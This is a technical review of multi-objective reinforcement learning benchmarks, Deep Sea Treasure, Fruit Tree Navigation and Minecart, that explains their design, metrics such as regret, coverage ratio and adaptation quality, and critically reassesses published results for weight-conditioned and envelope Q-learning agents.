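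### The 2019 results with changing weights

Abels and colleagues used an image version of their redesigned map, in which the agent sees a picture of the grid instead of the submarine's coordinates. Mossalam and colleagues had introduced this format in 2016. The weights jumped every 5,000 steps in one scenario and drifted in the other. The table gives the average regret per episode over ten runs.

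| Agent | Jumps, whole run | Jumps, last 25,000 steps | Drift, whole run | Drift, last 25,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns each objective separately | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| One network, trained on the current weights | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| A store of separate networks | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.126 |
| Weight-conditioned network | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
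| Weight-conditioned network with a more varied memory | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.014 |

The weight-conditioned network did best in both scenarios. With a memory designed to keep varied episodes, its late regret was about two thirds lower than that of the network trained only on the current weights.

The store of separate networks beat that baseline when the weights jumped but had more than twice the baseline's regret when they drifted. It picks a starting network by comparing the returns that its networks predict, and Abels and colleagues conclude that these predictions become accurate enough only after long training. Drifting weights don't allow such long training. If a paper had tested only jumps, the store would have ranked above the baseline.

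The agent that learned each objective separately did worse than the baseline in both scenarios. It learned how to finish as fast as possible and how to get the most treasure, but a good compromise between the two requires a different route.

The small differences in the table are less convincing because the averages come without any measure of spread. Regret also barely penalizes a wrong choice when neighboring treasures have similar utilities. On MO-Gymnasium's convex map, at equal weights, the five treasures from 11.5 to 19.6 have utilities between 3.25 and 3.55, so an agent that always picked the wrong one of these five would lose at most 0.3. Abels and colleagues suspect that this closeness also hurt the store of networks, because prediction errors can be larger than the differences between its policies.

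These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Pareto Q-learning solved both maps in Felten and colleagues' 2023 runs. A new agent with low regret on these maps has passed little more than a basic check.

### What a tiny environment is good for

Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, count 60 squares that the submarine can reach. With four moves from each, a table of about 240 entries is enough to solve the task, and they see this as a strong argument for testing deep learning agents on harder problems. Abels and colleagues describe the image version as relatively trivial because it has only around 50 distinct states. (The counts probably differ because only the first includes the ten treasure squares, where the episode ends.) A network can memorize 50 images, so success is weak evidence that an agent can cope with states it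 has never seen.

The map's small size is also the reason to use it. Runs take little compute, so a researcher can use many random seeds and several schedules of weight changes. The optimum is known exactly, so any regret comes from the agent and not from a poor estimate of the best attainable utility.

This holds even when the weights change in the middle of an episode, a case the library's known fronts don't cover. Suppose the submarine has moved five squares to the right along the surface when all the weight shifts to time. At the start, the best choice under those weights would have been the nearest treasure, one step away. Now that treasure is six steps away and the one directly below is four, so the submarine should dive. A few lines of code can compute the best choice for every square and every weight vector, and Deep Sea Treasure is probably the easiest place to test whether an agent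 handles such a switch correctly.

Exact answers take much more computation once the moves are uncertain. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) tried a version with randomness, divided into ten subproblems of increasing size. The exact algorithm solved the first six but exceeded a 96-hour limit on the larger ones, so the paper had to use approximations for those. The original Deep Sea Treasure is deterministic, which makes it easy to score but means it can't show how an agent weighs a risky route against a safe one when priorities change.

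Deep Sea Treasure also has only two objectives, so there is only one weight to vary. An agent only has to learn an ordered list of treasures and the weights at which to switch from one to the next. Cassimon and colleagues propose a version with fuel as a third objective. The submarine uses fuel to accelerate, and it sees how far away each treasure is, so designers could move the treasures between episodes without making the task impossible. There are up to 7,260 states and 49 actions. Some easy deductions from the original no longer hold. In the original, running out of time is always worse than reaching some treasure, but in the new version at least one solution that runs out of time is on the Pareto front. Cassimon and colleagues point out a loophole in their design. A submarine that hits the sea floor stops dead without using any fuel, so an agent could learn to crash instead of using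 fuel to brake.

### Saying which map was used

The most important detail to report alongside the name "Deep Sea Treasure" is the set of treasure values, because an agent that ignores the weights loses about 2% of the attainable utility with the original values and nearly half with the convex ones. MO-Gymnasium has the convex map, the original concave one, and a third that the Farama Foundation's *Grid-World* page describes as a harder version of the concave map. A researcher who tests an agent on the default environment and cites Vamplew and colleagues has cited a different front from the one used in the test. It is safest to print the ten treasure values and their step counts, along with the share of test weights for which each treasure is best.

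The rules also vary between papers. According to Cassimon and colleagues, the original limit was 1,000 steps per episode, but *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) used 200 and *gTLO* (2022) used 50. In *A Distributional View*, a move into the sea floor has no effect, while in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* it ends the episode. These differences don't change the Pareto front, but they change how much a lost submarine is penalized, and so affect any regret summed during learning. A description of the benchmark should also include the discount factor, because it shifts the weights at which a different treasure becomes best.

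The order of the rewards is easy to get wrong because sources differ. The Farama Foundation's page lists the time penalty first in its text but treasure first in its reward limits (23.7 and −1). *A Distributional View* puts time first. A weight vector of (0.9, 0.1) sends the submarine to the deepest treasure if treasure comes first and to the nearest if time does, so an agent that follows its weights perfectly can appear to have learned them backward.

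## Fruit Tree Navigation: many optimal policies and hidden weights

In Fruit Tree Navigation, an agent walks down a tree to one of up to 128 fruits, each of which is the best choice for some weights. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced it to test whether a single network can learn many optimal policies and use the right one for each weight vector.

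The agent starts at the root of a full binary tree of depth 5, 6 or 7 and goes left or right at each node until it reaches one of the 32, 64 or 128 leaves, where the episode ends. The agent observes only its row and its position in that row. Its reward is zero until the leaf, which returns six numbers, one each for protein, carbohydrates, fats, vitamins, minerals and water.

### Why every leaf counts

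*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes every fruit as lying on the Pareto front. That alone wouldn't make the tree a good test, because all ten treasures on the original Deep Sea Treasure map are also on the Pareto front, yet eight of them are never optimal under linear weights. Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that every leaf is optimal for some weight vector, so all the leaves belong to the convex coverage set.

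The stronger claim follows from how they built the fruits. For each leaf they drew six numbers from a normal distribution, dropped the minus signs and divided by the length of the vector, so every fruit $\mathbf{r}_i$ has length 1. Now choose weights in proportion to fruit $i$'s own nutrients. Its utility and that of any other fruit $j$ are

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i=\frac{1}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert_1},\qquad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_j=\frac{\cos\theta_{ij}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert_1}$$

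where $\lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of fruit $i$'s nutrients and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two fruits. The cosine is below 1 unless the fruits are identical, so fruit $i$ wins. Discounting doesn't disturb this, because all the leaves are equally far from the root. The reward limits on MO-Gymnasium's *Fruit-Tree* page are 0 and 10, which suggests fruits of length 10 instead of 1, but a common scale doesn't affect which fruit is best either.

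An agent that ignores the weights loses less utility than the number of leaves might suggest. A fruit of length 10 with equal amounts of all six nutrients has $10/\sqrt{6}\approx 4.08$ of each, so its utility is 4.08 under any weights that sum to 1. No fruit can give more than 10 times the length of the weight vector. Yang and colleagues drew their test weights as positive values from a normal distribution and scaled them to sum to 1. If that distribution is centered on zero, the balanced fruit achieves on average about 83% of the maximum. An agent that always went to such a fruit (if its tree had one) would lose at most about 17% on average.

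### The envelope update

Q-learning estimates the return that an agent can expect after taking each action in each state. It improves an estimate by moving it toward a target, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In a weight-conditioned version, the network takes the state $s$ and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and outputs a return vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ for each action $a$. The plain scalarized target looks for the best next action under the current weights:

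$$\mathbf{y}=\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a,\mathbf{w})$$

Envelope Q-learning, Yang and colleagues' algorithm, also searches the estimates that the network gives for other weights $\mathbf{w}'$:

$$\mathbf{y}=\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*),\qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*)=\arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'}\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a,\mathbf{w}')$$

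The current weights still do all the scoring. The other weight vectors only supply more candidates.

Suppose there are two nutrients, and the agent is at a node a few steps above the leaves. For weights (0.9, 0.1), the network predicts that the agent will end at a fruit with (6, 8), which has a utility of 6.2. For weights (0.6, 0.4), it has already learned the way to a fruit with (8, 6). That fruit would have a utility of 7.8 under (0.9, 0.1), but the scalarized update for those weights leaves it out and uses 6.2. The envelope update includes it and uses 7.8, so what the agent learned under one weight vector improves its behavior under another.

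During training, the agent draws a weight vector for each episode, usually takes the action with the highest estimated utility, and stores every step in memory. For an update, it samples a batch of stored steps and a set of $N_\omega$ weight vectors. It pairs each step with each vector and searches for the best candidate among the actions and the sampled vectors, because searching all possible weights would be infeasible. A leaf has no next state, so the target there is the fruit's reward vector.

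The network first learns to reduce the squared distance between its estimate and the target vector. The algorithm gradually replaces this loss with the difference between the two vectors' utilities. Yang and colleagues explain that the first loss has many local minima and the second is too flat, because many different vectors have the same utility.

They also prove that repeated exact updates converge to the best attainable utility for all weights. If each round of network training stays within $\epsilon$ of the exact update, the final error is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is a hundred times $\epsilon$, which is not very reassuring. Taking a maximum over more candidates also makes the target more likely to include an overestimate, though the algorithm uses a second, slowly updated network to limit this.

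### Coverage ratio and adaptation quality

Yang and colleagues score what the agent has found separately from what it does with given weights. Let $F$ be the set of return vectors the agent reached in testing and $C$ the convex coverage set. If $F\cap_\epsilon C$ contains the vectors in $F$ that match a member of $C$ within a relative tolerance $\epsilon$, the coverage ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac{|F\cap_\epsilon C|}{|F|},\qquad R=\frac{|F\cap_\epsilon C|}{|C|}$$

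Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's solutions that are optimal, and recall $R$ is the share of optimal solutions that it found. On the tree, precision is always 1 because every leaf is optimal for some set of weights. The ratio $2PR/(P+R)$ therefore overstates how many of the optimal solutions the agent found. For example, an agent that finds half the leaves scores 0.67.

Adaptation error is the average relative loss when the agent receives specific weights, and adaptation quality turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

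$$\mathrm{AE}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\frac{|u(\mathbf{w})-u^*(\mathbf{w})|}{u^*(\mathbf{w})}\right],\qquad \mathrm{AQ}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\mathrm{AE}}$$

Here $u(\mathbf{w})$ is the utility the agent obtains and $u^*(\mathbf{w})$ is the best attainable. The delivery van that confuses the motorway with the back roads has a perfect coverage ratio of 1 but an adaptation error of 43%. Adaptation error therefore detects this mistake, which hypervolume and expected utility miss. The van that always takes the ring road has a coverage ratio of 0.5 and an adaptation error of 13%.

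Adaptation quality is harder to compare across environments, because Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for the tree, 0.1 for a dialog task and 0.01 for Deep Sea Treasure. An error of 15% gives a quality of 0.40 on the tree and 0.998 on Deep Sea Treasure. Relative error also works poorly on Deep Sea Treasure, because the best utility on the convex map passes through zero at a treasure weight of about 0.27. This probably explains why one older method had an average error of nearly 14,000% there. Relative error works on the tree because utilities there are always positive.

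### The 2019 results

Yang and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and averaged the scores over five runs. The scalarized baseline is their version of Abels and colleagues' weight-conditioned network with a varied memory.

| Depth | Weights per update | Coverage, scalarized | Coverage, envelope | Quality, scalarized | Quality, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.936 | 0.971 | 0.794 | 0.858 |
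| 5 | 4 | 0.984 | 1 | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| 5 | 128 | 1 | 1 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.924 | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.765 | 0.986 | 0.770 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 128 | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.871 | 0.954 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.635 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.697 | 0.654 | 0.511 | 0.685 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.672 | 0.820 | 0.631 | 0.814 |

Both agents nearly solved the smallest tree but did much worse on the largest. At depth 7, the envelope agent's best coverage of 0.820 means it found about 89 of the 128 leaves, and its quality of 0.814 means an average loss of 2.3%. The scalarized agent found about 65 leaves and had an average loss of 5.9%. Its loss was 16.7% when it used one weight vector per update, roughly what an agent could lose by ignoring the weights and always choosing a balanced fruit.

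The envelope agent had higher adaptation quality in every row, but the table doesn't show that the search over other weights is the reason. With one weight vector per update, there are no other weights to search, so both algorithms maximize over actions alone. Even then, the envelope agent's coverage at depth 6 was 0.924, against 0.625 for the baseline. The gap may come from a difference in what the networks output. The baseline's network outputs a single utility for each action, while the envelope network outputs values for all six nutrients and so has more to learn from each fruit.

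At depth 5, with 128 weights per update, the envelope agent found all 32 leaves in every run, but its quality reached only 0.912, an average loss of about 1%. Since no leaf was missing, either the agent sometimes chose the wrong one or the score was calculated slightly incorrectly.

The training budget also makes the effect of depth hard to interpret. The same 5,000 episodes amount to 156 visits per leaf at depth 5 but 39 at depth 7, so some of the decline may reflect less practice on each leaf.

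### Later scores on the same tree

Most later papers report hypervolume, measured from zero on all six nutrients. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* compares its method with envelope Q-learning and *PD-MORL* (2022), which first solves the task separately for a few key weight vectors and then trains one network for all weights.

| Method | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope Q-learning | 6,920.58 | 8,427.51 | 6,395.27 |
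| PD-MORL | 6,920.58 | 9,299.15 | 11,419.58 |
| Latent-conditioned policy gradient | 6,920.58 | 9,302.38 | 12,290.93 |

The highest possible hypervolume at depth 7 is 12,302.34, and the latent-conditioned method found the whole front in four of five runs, though this required very careful tuning. Its network takes random numbers instead of weights and produces a different policy for each draw. The user then chooses among these policies. Because the random numbers don't represent priorities, the result isn't evidence that the method follows weights.

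Hypervolume is a strange score for this tree in any case. A balanced fruit of length 10 covers a volume of about 4,630 by itself. A fruit of the same length with 9 units of protein and equal amounts of the other nutrients covers only about 250, although a user who cares mostly about protein would much prefer it. An agent could miss many specialized fruits and lose little hypervolume.

Researchers continue to use the tree. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a higher hypervolume than envelope Q-learning and PD-MORL, with a gap that widens as the tree gets deeper. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that learns from comparisons instead of a given reward matches an oracle baseline on expected utility. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a paper on managing telecom networks, still treats the deeper tree as a hard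 test of adapting to unseen weights.

### Inferring hidden weights

In their second test, Yang and colleagues put the trained agent in a task where each reward is a single number, computed with weights the agent can't see. The agent keeps its policy network fixed and searches for the weight input that earns the most reward.

The search assumes that the weights come from a normal distribution restricted to valid weight vectors, with means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ that sum to 1 and a fixed spread. The agent samples weights from this distribution, runs the policy they select, and observes the total reward. It then shifts the means toward values that did well, using policy gradients and random search, so as to solve

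$$\arg\max_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\mathcal{D}(\mu)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is now the single-number reward and $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the policy the network runs for $\mathbf{w}$.

The experiment on the tree of depth 6 used six tasks, each with all the hidden weight on one nutrient. After 15 episodes, the agent had put between 0.75 and 0.96 of its inferred weight on the right nutrient in every task. The result is good, but the task is easy, because an agent could try each of these six weight vectors once and keep the best. Even with mixed weights, an agent that remembered the fruits could visit six suitable leaves and solve six linear equations for the weights, since nothing in the tree is random.

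Super Mario is harder because the agent sees only images of the game. Yang and colleagues used only the first stage, while a later benchmark also changes the stages. They again put all the weight on one of the five objectives without telling the agent which one. After 100 episodes, the agent had inferred the following weights.

| Hidden objective | Envelope agent's weight on it | Envelope agent's largest weight | Scalarized agent's weight on it |
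|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right | 0.53 | Moving right, 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Time | 0.22 | Staying alive, 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Staying alive | 0.35 | Staying alive, 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Coins | 0.70 | Coins, 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Enemies | 0.23 | Coins, 0.39 | 0.07 |

Yang and colleagues describe the envelope agent's inferred weights as well aligned with the true weights, which seems too generous. The agent identified the right objective in only three of five games. The scalarized agent identified none, and on average it put less weight on the right objective than equal weighting would have. Yang and colleagues suggest that the envelope agent's policies didn't match its weights perfectly, and that similar weights can lead to the same returns. The second problem affects any method that infers weights from rewards, but it is harmless if the agent ends up with the right policy. Inferred weights don't show whether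 it did, so the utility the agent earned after the search would have been more informative.

The agent also received the ordinary game score as its reward. It put 0.37 of the weight on moving right and 0.23 on time. This fits how people play, but here there is no true weight vector to check against.

In the dialog task, the agent is told the weights instead of having to infer them. It answers questions about restaurants in Cambridge, earning 20 points for a successful conversation and losing one for each turn. After 3,000 simulated training conversations, Yang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 more with random weights on success and brevity. The envelope agent succeeded 89.5% of the time with an average utility of 2.65, against 86.4% and 2.38 for the scalarized agent. But a policy trained only for weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on success averaged 2.53 without adapting to the test weights.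 That is 0.12 below the envelope agent, and the reported spread on these utilities is about 0.22, so following the weights barely improved the average.

### Memory without control

The tree is mainly a test of memory. An agent could visit all 128 leaves once, record their fruits, and then choose the best leaf for any weights with zero regret. Training lasts 5,000 episodes, 39 times as many as this would take. As expected, Pareto Q-learning solved the tree exactly in Felten and colleagues' runs. A network that scores poorly has failed to store or retrieve the fruits, which is useful to know before trying it on harder problems.

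Each test vector normally has one best leaf, so MORL-Baselines' default of 50 vectors can check at most 50 of the 128.

The fruits on neighboring leaves are also unrelated, since Yang and colleagues drew each one independently. A robot asked to save slightly more energy can usually walk slightly slower, and a network can exploit the similarity between the two policies. On the tree, when a small change in weights makes a different fruit best, the agent needs a different first move about half the time. This makes the tree unusually difficult for networks that blend nearby policies, and it doesn't reward a kind of generalization that many real tasks allow.

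If the weights changed midway through an episode, the agent could do little in response because it cannot move back up the tree. After three moves in a tree of depth 6, it can reach only 8 of the 64 leaves. The test would still be fair, since the best of those 8 is easy to look up.

Fruit Tree Navigation has twice as many objectives as Minecart, and Yang and colleagues call it a scaled-up, more complex version of that benchmark. But its agent makes at most seven choices, each with a deterministic result, and never has to steer, brake or recover from a mistake. A high score on the tree is very weak evidence that an agent could carry out a new policy that required any of these skills.

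## Minecart: weights that change while the agent learns

In Minecart, the agent drives a cart from a base to one of five mines, digs up two kinds of ore, and brings them back to sell. Abels and colleagues designed it in 2019 because existing image-based tests, such as Deep Sea Treasure, were too easy. They used it to test agents while the weights on their objectives changed during training.

### The cart and the mines

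The agent has six actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right, mine, and do nothing, which lets the cart coast. The cart holds 1.5 units of ore. Each dig yields a random amount of each ore, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around the mine's average. Everything else is deterministic. The agent sees two images of the map, shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels, in which two bars on the cart show how much of each ore it holds. Digging with a full cart still burns fuel, and because yields vary, the agent has to watch the bars instead of counting digs to know when the cart is full.

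Running the engine uses 0.005 units of fuel per step. Accelerating uses a further 0.025 and digging a further 0.05. The agent gets a negative reward for fuel at every step but a positive reward for ore only at the end of a trip, so an agent that has never completed a trip has received only negative rewards.

The table below numbers the mines from 1 to 5. The yields are Abels and colleagues', and the other columns follow from them.

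| Mine | Ore 1 per dig | Ore 2 per dig | Digs to fill the cart | Full load (ore 1, ore 2) | Fuel for digging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 8 | (1.5, 0) | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 6 | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 6 | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 8 | (0, 1.5) | 0.44 |

The weights are the day's prices for the two ores and for fuel. Linear utility is the profit from a trip here, whereas elsewhere it is often only a convenient assumption. Suppose ore 1 sells for 0.5, ore 2 sells for 0.3 and fuel costs 0.2. Ignoring fuel for driving, a load from mine 1 earns 0.75 − 0.088 = 0.662, and a load from mine 3 earns 0.6 − 0.044 = 0.556. If the ore prices move to 0.41 and 0.39, mine 1 earns only 0.527, while mine 3 still earns 0.556. The cart should now go to mine 3, which earns more because it fills the cart in half the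 digs and so uses less fuel.

Mines 2 and 4 are never the best choice. When one ore is worth more, they fill part of the cart with the less valuable ore, and when the prices are equal, mine 3 is quicker. Four loads from mine 3 and one from mine 1 contain the same amount of each ore as five loads from mine 2, but digging them takes 1.32 units of fuel instead of 1.65.

That leaves three useful mines. When the weight on fuel is higher, the cart should accelerate less on the way, so each mine has a fast and a slow policy. At the discount factor of 0.98 that Abels and colleagues used, this gives seven weight regions.

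| Prices | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Fuel very expensive | Collect nothing |
| Ores worth about the same, fuel cheap | Drive quickly to mine 3 and dig until full |
| Ores worth about the same, fuel more expensive | Drive slowly to mine 3 and dig until full |
| Ore 1 worth more, fuel cheap | Drive quickly to mine 1 and dig until full |
| Ore 1 worth more, fuel more expensive | Drive slowly to mine 1 and dig until full |
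| Ore 2 worth more, fuel cheap | Drive quickly to mine 5 and dig until full |
| Ore 2 worth more, fuel more expensive | Drive slowly to mine 5 and dig until full |

### The two schedules

Under *sparse* changes, Abels and colleagues drew new weights every 50,000 steps from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter set to 1, which makes all weight vectors equally likely. Some draws don't require a new policy because they land in the same region as the previous draw. This would happen in one draw out of seven if the seven regions were equally large, and unequal regions make it more common.

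Under *regular* changes, the weights moved linearly toward a new random target every 10 episodes. Neither schedule comes from real price data.

The agents learned throughout, and Abels and colleagues plotted cumulative regret, the running total of each agent's losses. The curve's slope is the agent's loss per episode, so the curve is flat once an agent has mastered every weight vector. The total is the right measure for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, but the slope at the end matters more for one that stops learning beforehand.

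### One network for all prices

The conditioned network is Abels and colleagues' version of a weight-conditioned policy. Its first layers turn the images into features, and only the later layers receive the objective weights, since the cart's position doesn't depend on the price of ore. These later layers output 18 numbers, the expected return on each of the three objectives for each of the six actions.

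The difficulty is deciding which weights to train on. If the network trains only on the current weights $\mathbf{w}_t$, it may forget what it learned for others. If it trains on a random mixture of past weights, it adapts slowly to today's prices. Abels and colleagues therefore train it on two weight vectors at once, the current one and a random one $\mathbf{w}_j$ from those it has already encountered. For a stored step with state $s$ and action $a$, the loss is

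$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,\big|\mathbf{y}(\mathbf{w}_t)-\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}_t)\big|+\big|\mathbf{y}(\mathbf{w}_j)-\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}_j)\big|\,\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{y}(\mathbf{w})$ is the plain scalarized target, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action under $\mathbf{w}$. One stored step can serve both weight vectors because prices don't affect what happens when the cart turns or digs. They only affect what the agent should do next. Training the same step on two weight vectors also forces the network to learn that one situation can have different values at different prices.

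### A separate network for each region

The multi-network agent applies Natarajan and Tadepalli's store of policies to neural networks. It trains one network for the current weights. When the weights change, it keeps that network only if it's the best so far, within a small margin, for at least one weight vector the agent has encountered. It then deletes any older network that is no longer the best for any of those weight vectors. Seven good networks would be enough for Minecart.

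This protects it well against forgetting, because training on the current objective weights can't overwrite a stored network. However, it uses the networks' own predictions of their returns to choose which ones to keep and which one to copy as a starting point for new objective weights. A network that overestimates its returns can therefore replace a better one.

### Why an ordinary memory harms adaptation

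Both kinds of agent learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample during training. An ordinary buffer discards the oldest steps first. Under the sparse schedule, for example, a buffer of 100,000 steps would hold experience from only the last two or three weight vectors. If ore 1 was expensive throughout that time, nearly every trip in the buffer goes to mine 1. If ore 2 then becomes expensive, the agent has almost no examples of a profitable trip to mine 5.

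A larger buffer would only postpone the problem, and useful trips might make up a tiny fraction of it. Going back to random exploration after each weight change would find new trips, but the agent would lose money while exploring.

Diverse experience replay splits the replay buffer in half. One half works like a standard buffer. When an episode leaves that half, the agent considers it for the other half, which keeps episodes with varied returns. The agent measures variety by crowding distance, which scores how far an episode's return vector lies from its neighbors on each objective. If the second half holds dozens of trips for ore 1 and only one that brought back 1.5 units of ore 2, the ore 2 trip scores high, so the agent keeps it and discards one of the nearly identical ore 1 trips.

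The diverse half of the buffer stores whole episodes because the reward for ore comes only at the end. To learn that digging at mine 5 is worthwhile, the agent has to pass the value of the sale back through every step of the journey home, which it can't do if a step is missing.

Abels and colleagues also tried two existing methods for choosing which experience to keep. One keeps steps where the agent's action looked far from optimal, but an action that is a mistake under one set of weights may be right under another. When weight changes were sparse, this method raised the conditioned network's late regret from 0.184 to 0.467. The other method tries to match the overall distribution of past experience, and it lowered regret only to 0.155, compared with 0.068 for diverse replay.

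### The 2019 results

The table gives average regret per episode over the last 250,000 steps, from ten runs. The baseline is a single network that trains on the current weights and doesn't receive them as an input.

| Agent | Sparse, ordinary replay | Sparse, diverse replay | Regular, ordinary replay | Regular, diverse replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| Multi-network | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
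| Conditioned network | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Conditioned, current weights only | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Conditioned, past weights only | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Past weights only, one utility per action | 0.302 | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.267 |

These figures are easier to judge against the best possible profit. A cart can sell at most 1.5 units of ore per trip. When all weight vectors are equally likely, the higher of the two ore prices averages 0.5, so the best average utility would be 0.75 even with free fuel and no discounting. The baseline's regret of 0.275 under sparse changes is more than a third of the attainable utility, and the conditioned network's 0.068 with diverse replay is at least 9%. Abels and colleagues say the conditioned network always comes close to optimality, which seems a little generous. Some of the remaining loss may come from exploration,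 since the agents kept taking random actions 5% of the time.

Under sparse weight changes, Abels and colleagues found no significant difference between the multi-network agent and the conditioned network when both used diverse replay. The conditioned network learned faster, with an average regret of 0.180 over the whole run, compared with 0.191 for the multi-network agent.

Under regular changes, but not sparse ones, the multi-network agent did much worse than the baseline, even though the baseline had settled on one policy for all weights. As on the Deep Sea Treasure map, its networks had too little time to learn accurate predictions, so the agent kept discarding newer, more accurate networks in favor of older ones that overestimated their returns.

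The conditioned network trained only on current weights shows the opposite pattern. With ordinary replay, it had the highest regret in the table under sparse changes and the lowest under regular ones. It overfits to the current weights and forgets the others when the weights stay fixed for 50,000 steps, but not when they keep changing. On the Deep Sea Treasure map, the same agent did markedly worse than the full conditioned network under both schedules, so the value of training on old weights also depends on the environment.

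Abels and colleagues conclude that the conditioned network "dominates all other algorithms" with and without diverse replay. This overstates the late figures, where the network comes second in three of the four columns. The better argument for it is that it was never far from the best, while the agents that narrowly beat it in one column did much worse in another.

The agents in the last two rows both train only on past weights, but they differ in whether they predict a return for each objective or a single utility. Predicting separate returns lowered regret in every column. This fits the results on Fruit Tree, where a network with separate values for the nutrients also did better.

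So a good score on one schedule doesn't show that an agent is robust to changing weights in general. Abels and colleagues tested two schedules, but their sparse changes are large and rare, and their regular changes are small and frequent, so the results don't show whether size or frequency matters more. For example, diverse replay made little difference to the conditioned network under regular changes. They explain that the buffer still contains relevant experience when changes are small and regular, but frequent changes would fill an ordinary buffer with varied trips even if each change were large. Drawing completely new weights every few episodes would help to separate the two explanations, as would holding the weights for 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps and plotting regret against the interval.

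The sparse scores also come from few weight vectors, about five per run in the last 250,000 steps, or about 50 over ten runs. The table of results has no measure of spread. Small differences, such as 0.063 against 0.068, are therefore not meaningful, but the gap between 0.069 and 0.670 is far too large to be due to chance.

### How later papers use Minecart

Minecart is now a standard test, but the later papers discussed here dropped the schedules. They train an agent and then score either its performance on a fixed set of weights or the set of policies it found.

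Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, averaged utility over 100 evenly spaced weight vectors. They introduced GPI-LS and GPI-PD, and they kept a good deal of the 2019 method. Their network takes the weights as input, and it trains on the current weights plus one other vector, which they credit with preventing forgetting. When the agent acts, it also considers what it learned for the other weights $\mathbf{w}'$ in a stored set $\mathcal{M}$:

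$$\pi(s;\mathbf{w})=\arg\max_{a}\,\max_{\mathbf{w}'\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}')$$

This resembles the search in envelope Q-learning, but here the agent uses it to choose actions as well as to compute training targets. If the network has a poor policy for the current prices but a good one for similar prices, the cart can follow the good one immediately.

Alegre and colleagues prove a limit on how much such an agent can lose at new weights. If $r_{\max}$ is the length of the largest reward vector, $\mathbf{w}_i$ are the weights it has trained on, and $\delta$ bounds the error of its policies at those weights, the loss is at most

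$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(r_{\max}\min_i\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_i\rVert+\delta\Big)$$

The bound shows that weights close to trained ones are safe, but it's too loose to be useful in practice on Minecart. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a largest reward of about 1.5, the first term is 150 times the distance to the nearest trained weights. Even to guarantee a loss below 0.75, the most an average trip could earn, the agent would need trained weights within 0.005 of the new ones.

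In practice, the method did far better than its guarantee. Both versions reached nearly zero maximum utility loss on Minecart. But the agent chose its own training weights, focusing on those where it expected to improve most. In the 2019 test, the prices changed regardless of the agent's progress. GPI-PD might cope well with that, since it can reuse old policies immediately, but its Minecart results don't test this.

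*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) also used evenly spaced test weights, with 15 random seeds. Its agent learns a few base policies and a second network that decides how to combine them in each state. It came close to the best returns on Minecart with only two or three base policies, although the environment has seven optimal ones. An agent that can switch between policies during a trip may therefore not need to store one for each weight region. The paper scales each score between the lowest and highest returns observed for those weights, so a perfect score matches the best observed return, which may not be optimal.

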